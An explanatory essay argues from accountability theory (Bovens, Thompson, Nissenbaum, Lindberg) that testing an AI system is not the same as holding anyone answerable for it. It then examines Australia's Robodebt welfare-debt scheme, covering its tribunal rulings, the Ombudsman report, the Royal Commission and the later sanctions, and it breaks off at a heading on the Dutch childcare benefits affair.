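# Why evaluating an AI system is not the same as holding anyone accountable for it

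## What accountability requires and what an evaluation supplies

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a test or measurement of what the system can do or tends to do. AI companies evaluate their models before releasing them, and governments and independent groups also run tests. Accountability is a relation between people or institutions in which someone has to explain their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. A company that tests its system carefully and publishes the scores has not been held accountable just by doing so, though discussions of AI often treat the two as the same. Scholars of public administration have studied for decades what accountability requires, and although they mostly wrote about ministers and government agencies, their distinctions apply quite well to AI.

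An evaluation can find a serious fault in a system without anyone having to answer for it. In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a model to rank emergency patients by urgency. A university group tests the model on 2,000 past cases and finds that it placed one in five of the patients who later needed intensive care near the back of the queue. The group's method is sound and its figures are correct, and it publishes them. But no rule obliges the hospital to reply, and it keeps using the model unchanged. Nobody outside the hospital has the authority to ask its managers why they bought the model or what they knew about it, and the company that built the model has disclaimed liability in the contract.

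### An actor, a forum and seven elements

Much recent writing on accountability for algorithms starts from a definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch public administration scholar, gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He wanted to establish whether the European Union suffered from "accountability deficits", but found that the word was too loose a term of approval to measure anything with, and likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He therefore defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor "may face consequences" afterwards. Both can be people or organisations, and the forum might be a superior, a minister, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office.

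The process usually has three stages. In the informing stage, the actor gives the forum data about its tasks, results or procedures, and after a failure it normally has to give reasons too. In the debating stage, the forum questions the actor and may doubt the information or the conduct. These two stages make up answerability, the duty to inform and reply before any consequence follows. In the judging stage, the forum passes judgement, for example by approving accounts, denouncing a policy or condemning an official, and a negative judgement often brings a penalty.

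Bovens splits the definition into seven elements, all of which must be present. He did not have AI tests in mind, but his list can be used to check what three common instruments supply on their own: the evaluation, the audit and the incident report. In an audit, someone other than those who run a system or organisation assesses it against stated criteria. An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, which the actor gives to an authority or the public by duty or by choice.

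| Element | Evaluation | Audit | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum stand in a relationship | No | Only if the auditor or the audit's recipient can call on the actor to answer | Only if it goes to a body that can take it up |
| The actor has an obligation | No | Only where a law, a contract or settled practice creates one | Only where reporting is a duty |
| The actor explains and justifies | No, it yields data | In part: auditors can ask staff for reasons | Often, in the actor's own words |
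| The account concerns the actor's conduct | No, it concerns the system's behaviour | Yes, if the criteria cover the organisation | Yes, as far as the actor describes it |
| The forum can pose questions | No | Yes, while the audit lasts | No |
| The forum can pass judgement | On the system only | Yes, against the stated criteria | No |
| The actor may face consequences | No | No | No |

The evaluation column is nearly empty, mostly for the reason in the fourth row. A test measures how a system behaves, while accountability concerns what people did, including who built the model, who bought it, and who kept using it after the nurses complained. A system could get the same bad score at a hospital that ran an honest trial and had bad luck as at one that ignored every warning, and a forum would want to know which kind of hospital it was dealing with.

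Of the kinds of evaluation, an audit comes closest to accountability. Bovens counts audit offices among the forums, and he accepts that an actor may take the obligation on itself, as with a voluntary audit. This matters for AI because much outside review happens by invitation. But a self-imposed obligation is weak, because the actor can usually lift it.

### Why publication is not enough

If the hospital itself had published the test results, it would have been transparent about its model but still not accountable for it in the narrow sense. Bovens regards openness as a prerequisite for accountability, because a forum needs information, but transparency "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum". Under his definition, someone in particular must receive the account and be able to ask questions about it. The definition excludes propaganda and accounts that the actor was free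 to shape however it liked.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) make the same argument about AI in *A relationship and not a thing*, and blame part of the confusion on grammar. The two words in "algorithmic accountability" seem to modify each other, so people start to talk about accountable algorithms, as if a system could become accountable by being documented well enough. They argue that accountability lies in the relations between developers, regulators and the public, and that it means little where the people affected have no formal way to demand changes.

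They are also wary of documentation for a more practical reason. The developer does most of it, and so decides which features and effects to record. The developer also has a motive not to look too hard for dangers, because courts can hold a company liable for those it knew about and did nothing to fix. They compare this to the tobacco companies, which knew what smoking did to people and concealed it. An independent evaluation corrects for some of this, since the tester chooses what to measure, but it still doesn't give anyone the right to demand changes.

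A stronger use of tests also falls outside the definition. If the health ministry forbade hospitals to use any triage model that misranks more than a small share of critical patients, a failed test would keep a model out of use, and the rule might well protect patients better than an inquiry after the deaths. But nobody would have to explain their conduct to anyone. Bovens classes such rules as control, a category that covers every way of directing conduct, including orders, financial incentives and accountability itself. He also distinguishes consultation from accountability. A hospital that asks patients' groups for their views before it buys a model lets them take part in the decision, which is worth doing, but this involves no justification, judgement or consequences. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because managers who expect hard questions next year will buy more carefully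 this year.

### Whether consequences belong in the definition

The seventh element is the one scholars argue about. Some think a judgement by the forum is enough for accountability, or even reporting, justification and debate alone. Bovens sides with the political scientists Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strom, who make the possibility of sanctions part of the definition. Without it, he thinks, there is only a "non-committal provision of information". The sanctions need only be possible. A parliament that questions a minister, finds the answers convincing and lets the matter drop has still held the minister to account, because it could have imposed a sanction.

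Bovens does, however, replace "sanctions" with the broader "consequences", mainly because of the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot fine or dismiss anyone, but they are often effective. They expose mismanagement and suggest a remedy. Parliament then presses the minister, who presses the head of the agency. Here the forum that judges is separate from the body that brings the consequences. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability, in contrast to vertical accountability, where the forum has formal power over the actor, and horizontal accountability, where the actor gives its account more or less voluntarily. A reviewer with no powers of its own can therefore matter a great deal if someone with powers acts on its findings.

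Consequences in this wide sense include fines, disciplinary measures, vetoes on the actor's decisions, calls for resignation, and rewards. They also include damage that nobody formally imposes. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who appeared before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism. The publicity ruined her public image and career.

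The main objection to the strict definition is that very little counts as accountability where no authority exists to punish anyone. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) mentions global politics, where no central government can impose sanctions. It treats a regime that lacks enforcement as a surrogate for accountability rather than dismissing it. In *Accountability* (2009), the political scientist Staffan Lindberg defends the strict definition against two scholars who had described pressure from civil society as accountability, even without any right to sanction. He objects that, on their view, decision-makers hold themselves to account only as much as they like.

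It seems right to measure AI companies against that objection, but the broad notion of consequences creates a problem. If bad publicity is enough, the university group's paper might satisfy the seventh element by itself, since a newspaper could report it and embarrass the hospital. The definition still excludes this case because the other six elements must also hold, and the hospital doesn't owe newspaper readers an explanation. Still, a company embarrassed by an outside test is a borderline case, and recording exactly what happened to it and who was responsible is more informative than arguing over whether to call it accountability.

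How much a missing consequence matters also depends on the purpose of accountability, and Bovens gives three. Democratic accountability lets voters and their representatives steer those who act for them. Constitutional accountability prevents the abuse of power, which requires a forum with strong powers of inquiry and penalties that deter. Accountability for learning gives organisations feedback that makes them better at their work. An evaluation on its own can do a fair amount for learning, because the hospital may fix its model simply because it wants a good one. But it does nothing to restrain a hospital that would rather not know about its model's faults. According to Bovens, even learning depends heavily on the possibility of sanctions, although too much threat makes people defensive and less candid.

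### Five kinds of forum, and the problem of many eyes

Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum, which want different information and apply different standards.

Political forums are voters, elected representatives, parties and, increasingly, the media. Accountability follows the chain of delegation in reverse: civil servants answer to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters. Legal forums are the courts. He considers legal accountability the least ambiguous of the five types because judges apply detailed standards from statutes and precedents. Administrative forums are the auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen and anti-fraud offices that have multiplied over recent decades. They carry out regular checks against prescribed norms, but most have few powers to enforce compliance and rely on the minister or parliament they report to.

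Professional forums consist of peers. A doctor, for example, answers to a disciplinary tribunal, which applies a code that binds every member of the profession. Social forums are interest groups, charities, clients and the public at large. Bovens has doubts about these because the actor usually has no formal duty towards them, it is often unclear who makes up the forum, and the forum often lacks the means to judge and sanction. Whether public panels and public reporting amount to full accountability is, for him, an empirical question.

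One of his footnotes gives a little evidence on that question. School inspectorates in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published their reports on individual schools online, in a form that allows comparison. There was little evidence that many parents changed schools or complained because of the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. So published evaluations can create a sense of obligation even when their audience hardly uses them. However, these reports came from a state inspectorate and the schools could not refuse inspection, neither of which is true of a voluntary test of an AI model.

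The hospital could face all five kinds of forum at once. A parliamentary committee would ask whether public money was well spent, and a court whether the hospital was negligent towards a particular patient. The health inspectorate would check its procedures, a medical tribunal would look at the doctor who followed the ranking, and a patients' association would want to know whether the hospital is safe. This is the problem of many eyes, in which one actor answers to several forums with different criteria and may satisfy one while failing another. A single test result will not suit them all. The one-in-five figure is close to what the inspectorate needs but is of almost no use to the tribunal.

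### Many hands, and four ways of dealing with them

A forum that wants an account also has to find someone to give it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Bovens adds that the passage of time makes this harder. Many people handle the same papers, some write rules and leave before the rules take effect, and newcomers continue practices nobody remembers choosing, so an organisation's conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". At the hospital, the people involved would include the purchasing committee, the supplier's engineers, whoever labelled the training data, the technician who set the cut-off for "urgent", and a medical director who signed the form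 and has since retired.

Forums have four strategies for coping with this.

Under corporate accountability, the forum holds the organisation itself to account, so it does not have to identify individuals. Courts and regulators often prefer this approach for that reason. The organisation is also the party best able to pay compensation and carry out reforms. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts these advantages and objects only to blaming the organisation alone. Doing so treats all its members as equally at fault or equally excused, whatever each of them did, and gives them little reason to act differently next time. Public bodies often have further protection. When Bovens wrote, most European countries exempted the state from criminal liability.

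Under hierarchical accountability, the minister or chief executive answers for everything and deals with subordinates internally, down the chain of command. This is quick, and everyone knows in advance who will have to answer for a failure. But the person at the top may have had little to do with it, so the person punished may not be the one at fault. Thompson observes that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, at least in politics, and that the gesture tends to end the search for anyone else responsible.

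Collective accountability allows the forum to pick any member of an organization and hold that person answerable for the whole. This solves the problem of many hands but is very hard to defend morally. Bovens illustrates this with the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The director who ordered secret accounts, the head of finance who condoned them and a statistician who merely processed data would all be equally answerable. He thinks the strategy suits little besides small bodies that decide together, such as some cabinets.

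Individual accountability judges each person on their own contribution. Bovens finds it the most morally adequate of the four. Medical tribunals work this way when they try to establish how far one physician met professional standards. Individual accountability is also the most laborious, because the forum has to reconstruct who did what.

Thompson has argued for the individual approach since 1980, when he wrote that hierarchical and collective responsibility distort the notion of responsibility. In the 2014 article he explains how to make it workable. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their actions or omissions helped cause it and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. Whether anyone meets these conditions depends largely on how one describes the outcome. Perhaps nobody can be identified as the cause of an oil spill's environmental damage, but it is possible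 to identify who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Thompson similarly narrows the excuse of ignorance. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular team would neglect a particular procedure, because some faults are common enough in organisations that any competent manager should expect them and take precautions.

Thompson concedes that after a great disaster, everybody's share of the blame may add up to less than the harm. For the future, he proposes that investigators separate individual errors from defects in the organisation's structure, and that someone then give named people the job of watching over that structure. This addresses the problem of many hands by adding more hands, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities", so that if the structure fails again, everyone will know whom to ask.

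Thompson's account of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how an otherwise excellent report can fail to identify who was responsible. The ten commissioners deliberately named no culprits; one co-chair later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Their 567-page report blamed a "failure of imagination" and noted that "information was not shared", without saying who had failed to share it. Thompson complains that reformers could not tell from this which offices to redesign. AI incident reports are prone to the same fault, and evaluations are even less useful for assigning responsibility, since a failing score contains no information about the people whose work led to it.

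### What computing adds

The problem of many hands is common to large organisations. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make it worse, and she identified three further barriers to accountability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, examined how machine learning had changed the four barriers.

Software already had the problem of many hands before machine learning, because several companies and many programmers contributed to it and it depended on other software and on hardware. Machine learning adds more people and steps. Some people formulate the problem and pick the data, others choose a type of model and train it many times, others select the best version, and another group monitors it in use. Many developers also start from a model that a large company trained for general purposes and adapt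 it to a specific task. If the hospital's triage model is built this way, its faults may come from the base model, the adaptation, or a mismatch between them. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the cause as a technical challenge that people can meet.

The barrier Nissenbaum called "bugs" is the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame. In 1996 this was often an obvious excuse. The excuse is more plausible now, because a statistical model will get some cases wrong however well its makers do their job.

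The "computer as scapegoat" is the practice of blaming the machine. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet plays a part in the death but has no intent. Calling systems intelligent encourages this practice, as does pointing to the randomness in their training.

Ownership without liability means that an industry claims strong property rights in its products but disclaims responsibility for what they do. The 2022 update describes suppliers who cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and manufacturers who blame users for misusing systems whose proper use was never clear.

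Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy, a figure its engineers have verified. When a patient whose tumour it missed complains, the engineers can answer that some misses were expected and that the system is performing as they said it would. If that answer doesn't account for the patient's case, they can call the miss a bug, and if that fails too, they can return to the overall rate. Somebody decided that a 6% error rate was tolerable for these patients and this disease, but the figure makes it easy to forget that this was a decision. An evaluation with no forum behind it may therefore give the actor a defence, as well as failing to supply accountability.

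The paper proposes standards of care for each stage of development, audits at each stage instead of one at the end, and strict liability, under which a company compensates victims even if nobody proves fault. Strict liability would shift the "bad luck" from victims to whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. The paper distinguishes it from accountability, which requires someone to step forward and answer for the harm, not just pay for it. The paper also adds a moral argument to Bovens's scheme, that people who caused harm through faulty action are natural candidates for the role of actor and those they harmed deserve a place in the forum. By that argument, the patients at the back of the hospital's queue should be able to ask questions, but at present they can't make anyone reply.

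### Objections to the narrow definition

Like Bovens, Lindberg wants a strict concept of accountability; he counted well over a hundred subtypes and usages of the word in the literature. But his conditions differ from Bovens's. He requires an agent who gives the account, a domain that it covers, a principal who receives it, the principal's right to demand information and justification, and the principal's right to punish the agent for failing to provide them. A right to punish the agent for the decisions themselves gives the principal extra leverage but is "not strictly necessary".

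As a result, Bovens and Lindberg read the ombudsman differently. Bovens has the ombudsman relying on parliament to impose consequences, while Lindberg points out that an ombudsman can go to court against an office that refuses to hand over information, and he considers that sufficient. The difference matters in practice for AI. Imagine a law that fines a developer for not filing an incident report but attaches no consequences to what the report reveals. Lindberg could call this accountability. On Bovens's definition, one would still have to ask whether anyone can judge the conduct in the report and whether consequences may follow from that judgement. His test is more demanding and fits the hospital better, since patients would hardly be satisfied if it were penalised only for filing reports late. Lindberg's version does identify a minimum that is easy to check, which is whether the actor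 faces any penalty for staying silent.

He also insists, more than Bovens does, that accountability requires standards, because a forum with no clear picture of acceptable behaviour cannot evaluate what it hears. The forum also needs verifiable evidence, which evaluations can supply. For example, an inspectorate that can measure how often the triage model errs does not have to take the hospital's word for it.

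Lindberg's scheme fits AI companies less well because it begins when a principal transfers decision-making power to an agent. Voters do this with governments, but the public never delegated anything to a private AI company. Bovens's forums need not be principals. Courts and professional tribunals, for example, call to account people who never worked for them.

Software engineers who want to build for accountability have to choose a definition of it. In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) compare Bovens's definition with Lindberg's. They advise computer scientists to state which one they mean, without deciding which is better, because the choice affects what a system must record. They think Bovens requires the actor to update the forum regularly, while Lindberg lets the principal demand an account at any time. This is slightly unfair to Bovens, who discusses inquiries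 after disasters as well as annual accounts.

Another objection is that accountability requires more than an actor and a forum. Metcalf and colleagues warn that a regulator who depends on companies to assess themselves will gradually adopt the companies' priorities. They want a third party, the public, to have the power to hold the forum to account, mainly through the courts. They admit that this is currently difficult in the United States. A man wrongly arrested by the Detroit police could sue over their use of facial recognition because he had been harmed personally, but the larger group put at risk by biased training data has no comparable way to sue.

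Most people still use the word "accountability" in a wider sense that the narrow definition sets aside. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is an actor's quality of being open, fair, responsive and willing to explain oneself, from accountability as a mechanism, which is the arrangement between actor and forum. Someone who studies the virtue asks whether officials behaved well, and finds a deficit where they were secretive or unresponsive. Someone who studies the mechanism asks whether anybody could call them to account, and finds a deficit where there is a loophole. Bovens considers both concepts useful, as long as people keep them apart. The virtue is much harder to define, because standards of good conduct vary with the role, the period and the observer's politics.

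Bovens's main example of measuring accountability as a virtue is a framework from the charity One World Trust, which rates large international organisations on transparency, participation, complaint handling and evaluation. Evaluating one's own work is therefore part of accountability in this sense, and a company that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results has some claim to be called accountable. But testing and publishing do not make it accountable in the sense of a mechanism. A secretive company that has to explain itself to a judge under oath lacks the virtue but is still subject to the mechanism. For AI the mechanism seems the better standard, since it does not depend on the company's continued good will.

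More accountability is not always better. Bovens reports research on an "accountability trap", in which administrators under constant scrutiny become good at satisfying the forums they answer to without getting better at their jobs. A developer that trains its models towards a known set of tests would have much the same problem.

### Five questions for every case

Novelli and colleagues divide accountability in AI into seven features: the context, the range of matters it covers, the agent, the forum, the standards, the process and the implications. Five questions are enough to compare actual cases, and they apply equally to a welfare agency, a car company and an AI laboratory.

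1. Who is the actor? It may be the organisation, its head or a particular employee, and with AI it may be the developer of a system or the body that uses it.
2. Who is the forum? The answer should be a body that can receive an account and respond to it. "The public" counts only where the public has some means of responding.
3. What must the actor disclose? The weight is on "must". What a company publishes by choice belongs in a separate column, and so does information about a system's behaviour that leaves out what people knew and decided.
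4. Who can question the actor and judge its conduct, and by what standard? One body may do the questioning and another the judging, as when an auditor's findings end up before a court.
5. What can follow, and who can bring it about? A penalty for failing to report is one thing and a penalty for the conduct itself is another. Informal consequences count too, if one can say what they were.

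## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, known as Robodebt, to demand money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Government lawyers, tribunal members and an ombudsman all assessed the scheme at some stage. Some of them identified its central fault early, the first before it had started, but it still ran for four years. In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, partly with the help of a risk-scoring model, and the government resigned over it.

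### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt applied a simple automated rule that involved no machine learning, and anyone with a set of payslips could have checked the result by hand. In Australia, the benefit a person may receive depends on their earnings in each fortnight, which they report to Centrelink, the benefits service then run by the Department of Human Services (DHS). Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt compared the two records. If they differed and the person did not explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income in each one. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), it also averaged the income of people who confirmed the employer's total online, and they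 had not been warned that this would happen.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 would have reduced it to zero, she appears to owe 13 times A$500, or A$6,500. DHS added a 10% "recovery fee", which brings the demand to A$7,150, although she owes nothing. The average also understates her earnings while she was working, but this doesn't reduce the apparent debt because she claimed no benefits then.

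Averaging would have given the right answer if the employer had stated the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to give the financial year. Exact dates would not have been enough for students and casual workers, whose pay changes from week to week. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard these cases, compared the method to working out one fortnight's rainfall by dividing the annual figure by 26.

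For years, DHS had compared its records with the tax office's and treated a discrepancy as a reason to look into a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies with as little human involvement as possible, and recipients had to disprove the debt. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep them for six months. The department left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters so that people would respond online.

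A proper evaluation would have found many problems with the scheme. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the Department of Human Services (DHS), so it could expect to use income averaging for most of the rest. DHS did not complete a proper evaluation of the pilots before it launched the full online system in September 2016. By late January 2017, according to its own figures, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

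The worst fault was legal, though, and government lawyers had already found it. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that the law required using actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, DHS officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that DSS thought the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. The version that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required.

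### Tribunal rulings that applied to one person

People who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. In March 2017 Carney heard one such case. He used his powers to put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department sent written submissions instead of attending, and did not answer two of his questions. Carney ruled that averaged income could not prove an overpayment and that there was therefore no debt in law.

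Many similar rulings followed. Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the tribunal's president, Justice Emilios Kyrou (Kyrou, 2024). DHS complied with each adverse ruling for the person concerned and appealed none of them, but it kept using averaging on everyone else.

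It could do so because the tribunal was not a court. A tribunal member reviewing a debt took the place of the official who had raised it and made that one decision again. When a higher court rules on a point of law, lower courts and officials have to follow the ruling in later cases, but a tribunal decision did not bind even other members of the tribunal. DHS relied on this, reasoning that since some members accepted averaging, it could reject the views of those who did not. The law did require the head of the department to have "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions, but the Royal Commission found that nobody had told the head about the adverse ones.

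An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions, and possibly then to the Federal Court. But a person whose debt the tribunal had cancelled had no reason to appeal, so only the department could take the matter further. Its lawyers reviewed the rulings and found no legal error. Kyrou quotes a recommendation from May 2018 against challenging one ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The first tier held its hearings in private and did not publish its decisions, so the next person with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing about earlier rulings.

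Carney went public in April 2018. In *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018), he used the American term "administrative non-acquiescence" for an agency that accepts a ruling in one case and leaves the policy unchanged. He pointed out that this rewards the few people with the stamina to pursue a case and disadvantages everyone else. It also made a test case in the courts harder to find, because claimants normally had to go through the tribunal before going to court, and those who did tended to win at the tribunal.

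In the terms of accountability theory, the tribunal was a forum with a very narrow remit. It could question the department, as Carney tried to, and pass judgement on a debt, but the only consequence it could impose was the loss of that debt. The government eventually repaid about 381,000 people, roughly 900 for every adverse ruling the tribunal made. An agency that wanted the savings could easily tolerate losses on that scale.

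### The Ombudsman's report and what officials withheld

In December 2016 and January 2017, the Australian press ran many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about them from debt collectors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can investigate federal agencies, opened an inquiry on his own initiative.

On 16 January 2017, officials from the Ombudsman's office met senior DSS staff, who did not mention the 2014 legal advice. DSS then obtained a new in-house opinion, which held that DHS could use averaged income "as a last resort" when people failed to supply information. The opinion cited no statute or case, and the Royal Commission found that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. DSS gave this opinion to the Ombudsman. When he pressed for any earlier advice, DSS also handed over the 2014 document, explaining that DHS had since changed the process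 so that people could correct the data. This explanation was false, because the plan had included that opportunity from the start. DSS withheld the instructions given to the lawyers for the 2014 advice, which would have shown this.

In his April 2017 report on Robodebt, the Ombudsman criticised many technical problems but accepted that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". He had decided not to raise whether averaging was lawful. DHS employees had a good deal of input into the text. DHS had paused the online system in January to make improvements and resumed it after the report came out. Ministers and officials then answered journalists, opposition politicians, academics and a critical Senate committee by citing the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

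An assessment meant to hold the department to account thus became its main defence. It is debatable how much of this was the Ombudsman's fault. Carney thought the Ombudsman had either not asked the legal question or not pressed it, and called this "an unforgivable mistake". The later inquiries showed how actively officials had misled him. But he had the 2014 advice, and the explanation that came with it made little sense. When he raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, DHS persuaded him to leave it out of his next report. The department also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to examine the scheme's problems, but never took delivery of the firm's critical report.

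### The Federal Court and the Royal Commission

Two women brought cases in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised DHS in March that averaging could not establish the debt. DHS recalculated the debt from other evidence and arrived at zero, hoping to end the case rather than argue the point and obtain a ruling. It had done the same in the tribunal, but this time it also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. A law firm had already sent DSS a draft opinion in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but DSS had neither acted on it nor asked for a final version.

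In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. That November the minister announced that DHS would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. A few days later the government settled the second case, *Amato*, and as part of the settlement the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Carney had ruled almost the same thing 32 months earlier, but the department now had to accept it because it came from the Solicitor-General and a court with authority over the department.

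Nobody had yet been made to explain why the scheme had lasted so long. The government that took office after the 2022 election set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to appear, under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She examined ministers and officials in public hearings and reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and described how officials had hidden its lack of a legal basis.

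A royal commission can't punish anyone. Holmes could make recommendations and refer people to bodies with powers over them. Bovens called this kind of arrangement diagonal accountability. She put the referrals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing later proceedings.

Several of her 57 recommendations, listed on the Royal Commission's website, dealt with the weaknesses that had let DHS disregard its assessors. She wanted public servants to have a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman, and the government to consider a body that would audit automated decisions. She also recommended publishing tribunal decisions with significant legal conclusions. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish such decisions. It can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president can refer an important issue to a senior panel, whose decisions other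 members must usually take into account. The president must also report systemic problems to ministers and to the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog that had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest. He concedes that an agency could still avoid a senior panel decision by settling the case first, as DHS did with *Masterton*, but the president could refer the issue to the council anyway. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2024) made early use of the new rules in December 2024, when it proposed that the council investigate a different problem with how income had been apportioned in welfare debts. This time the department had cooperated in identifying the problem.

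### Who bore the consequences

In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund A$746 million and write off debts of A$1.751 billion. That November it also settled a class action for A$112 million. The settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and the claimants' lawyers sought more compensation. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The total cost to the government was more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the victims were due to receive the new money before the end of 2026. All of the money comes from taxpayers rather than from the people who designed or defended the scheme.

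In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the federal civil service, announced the results of disciplinary inquiries into individual officials. Of the 16 people referred to it, 12 had breached the code of conduct, a total of 97 times. The commission named two former heads of DHS, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Campbell's failings included not making sure in 2017 that the department sought legal advice about the scheme. Leon had told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". The investigators did not uphold an allegation that Campbell had misled Cabinet.

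Both of them had left the public service, as had six of the other ten, so none of these eight could be punished. For the next five years they must disclose the finding if asked when they apply for government work. The Australian Public Service Commission recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four who were still employed, and one of these retired before the sanction took effect. Parliament had to change the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commission could investigate former department heads. According to the commission's *Part A*, the Royal Commission had referred only people who could still be sanctioned, and ministers and department heads added the others.

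The inquiry at least showed that the problem of many hands is manageable. Dozens of officials had worked on Robodebt, but the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* attributed it to the poor decisions of "a relatively small number of public servants". The investigators could describe specific acts and omissions, such as failing to pass on a concern that the policy was unlawful, but by then most of the people responsible could no longer be disciplined.

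### The anti-corruption commission's refusal and reversal

Holmes had also referred six people, including Morrison and Campbell, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had opened only days earlier. In April 2024 it decided to take no action. Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that it gave two reasons. The Royal Commission had already explored their conduct fully, and the anti-corruption commission could not impose sanctions itself.

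The decision provoked complaints to the commission's own overseer, an independent inspector, and it took this second forum to correct the commission's failure to do its job. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, which in law amounted to "officer misconduct", and recommended that someone else reconsider the matter. Geoffrey Nettle, a retired High Court judge, did so and decided in February 2025 that all six cases required investigation.

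A deputy commissioner then held private hearings over 35 days and questioned the six and 33 other witnesses. In its report, published on 11 March 2026, the commission found that two people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four.

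It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Their key admissions in the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Witnesses who must answer questions usually get some protection against the use of their answers, so an inquiry that finds out what happened may leave prosecutors with little they can use. In this case, the public learned who had deceived the Ombudsman nine years earlier, and the main consequence was the finding itself and the damage to two reputations.

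The government released the sealed chapter that same month, and the attorney-general told parliament that all the investigations from the Royal Commission were complete. Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising", quoted in Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The public service commissioner had disagreed in 2024, saying that individuals had been held to account and had "borne the consequences". On the narrow definition he has a point, since many of them had to explain themselves to bodies that judged them. But the penalties were slight for a scheme that the Royal Commission linked to serious harm.

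A staff member at Services Australia, which replaced DHS, alleges that the agency mistreated her for giving evidence to the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

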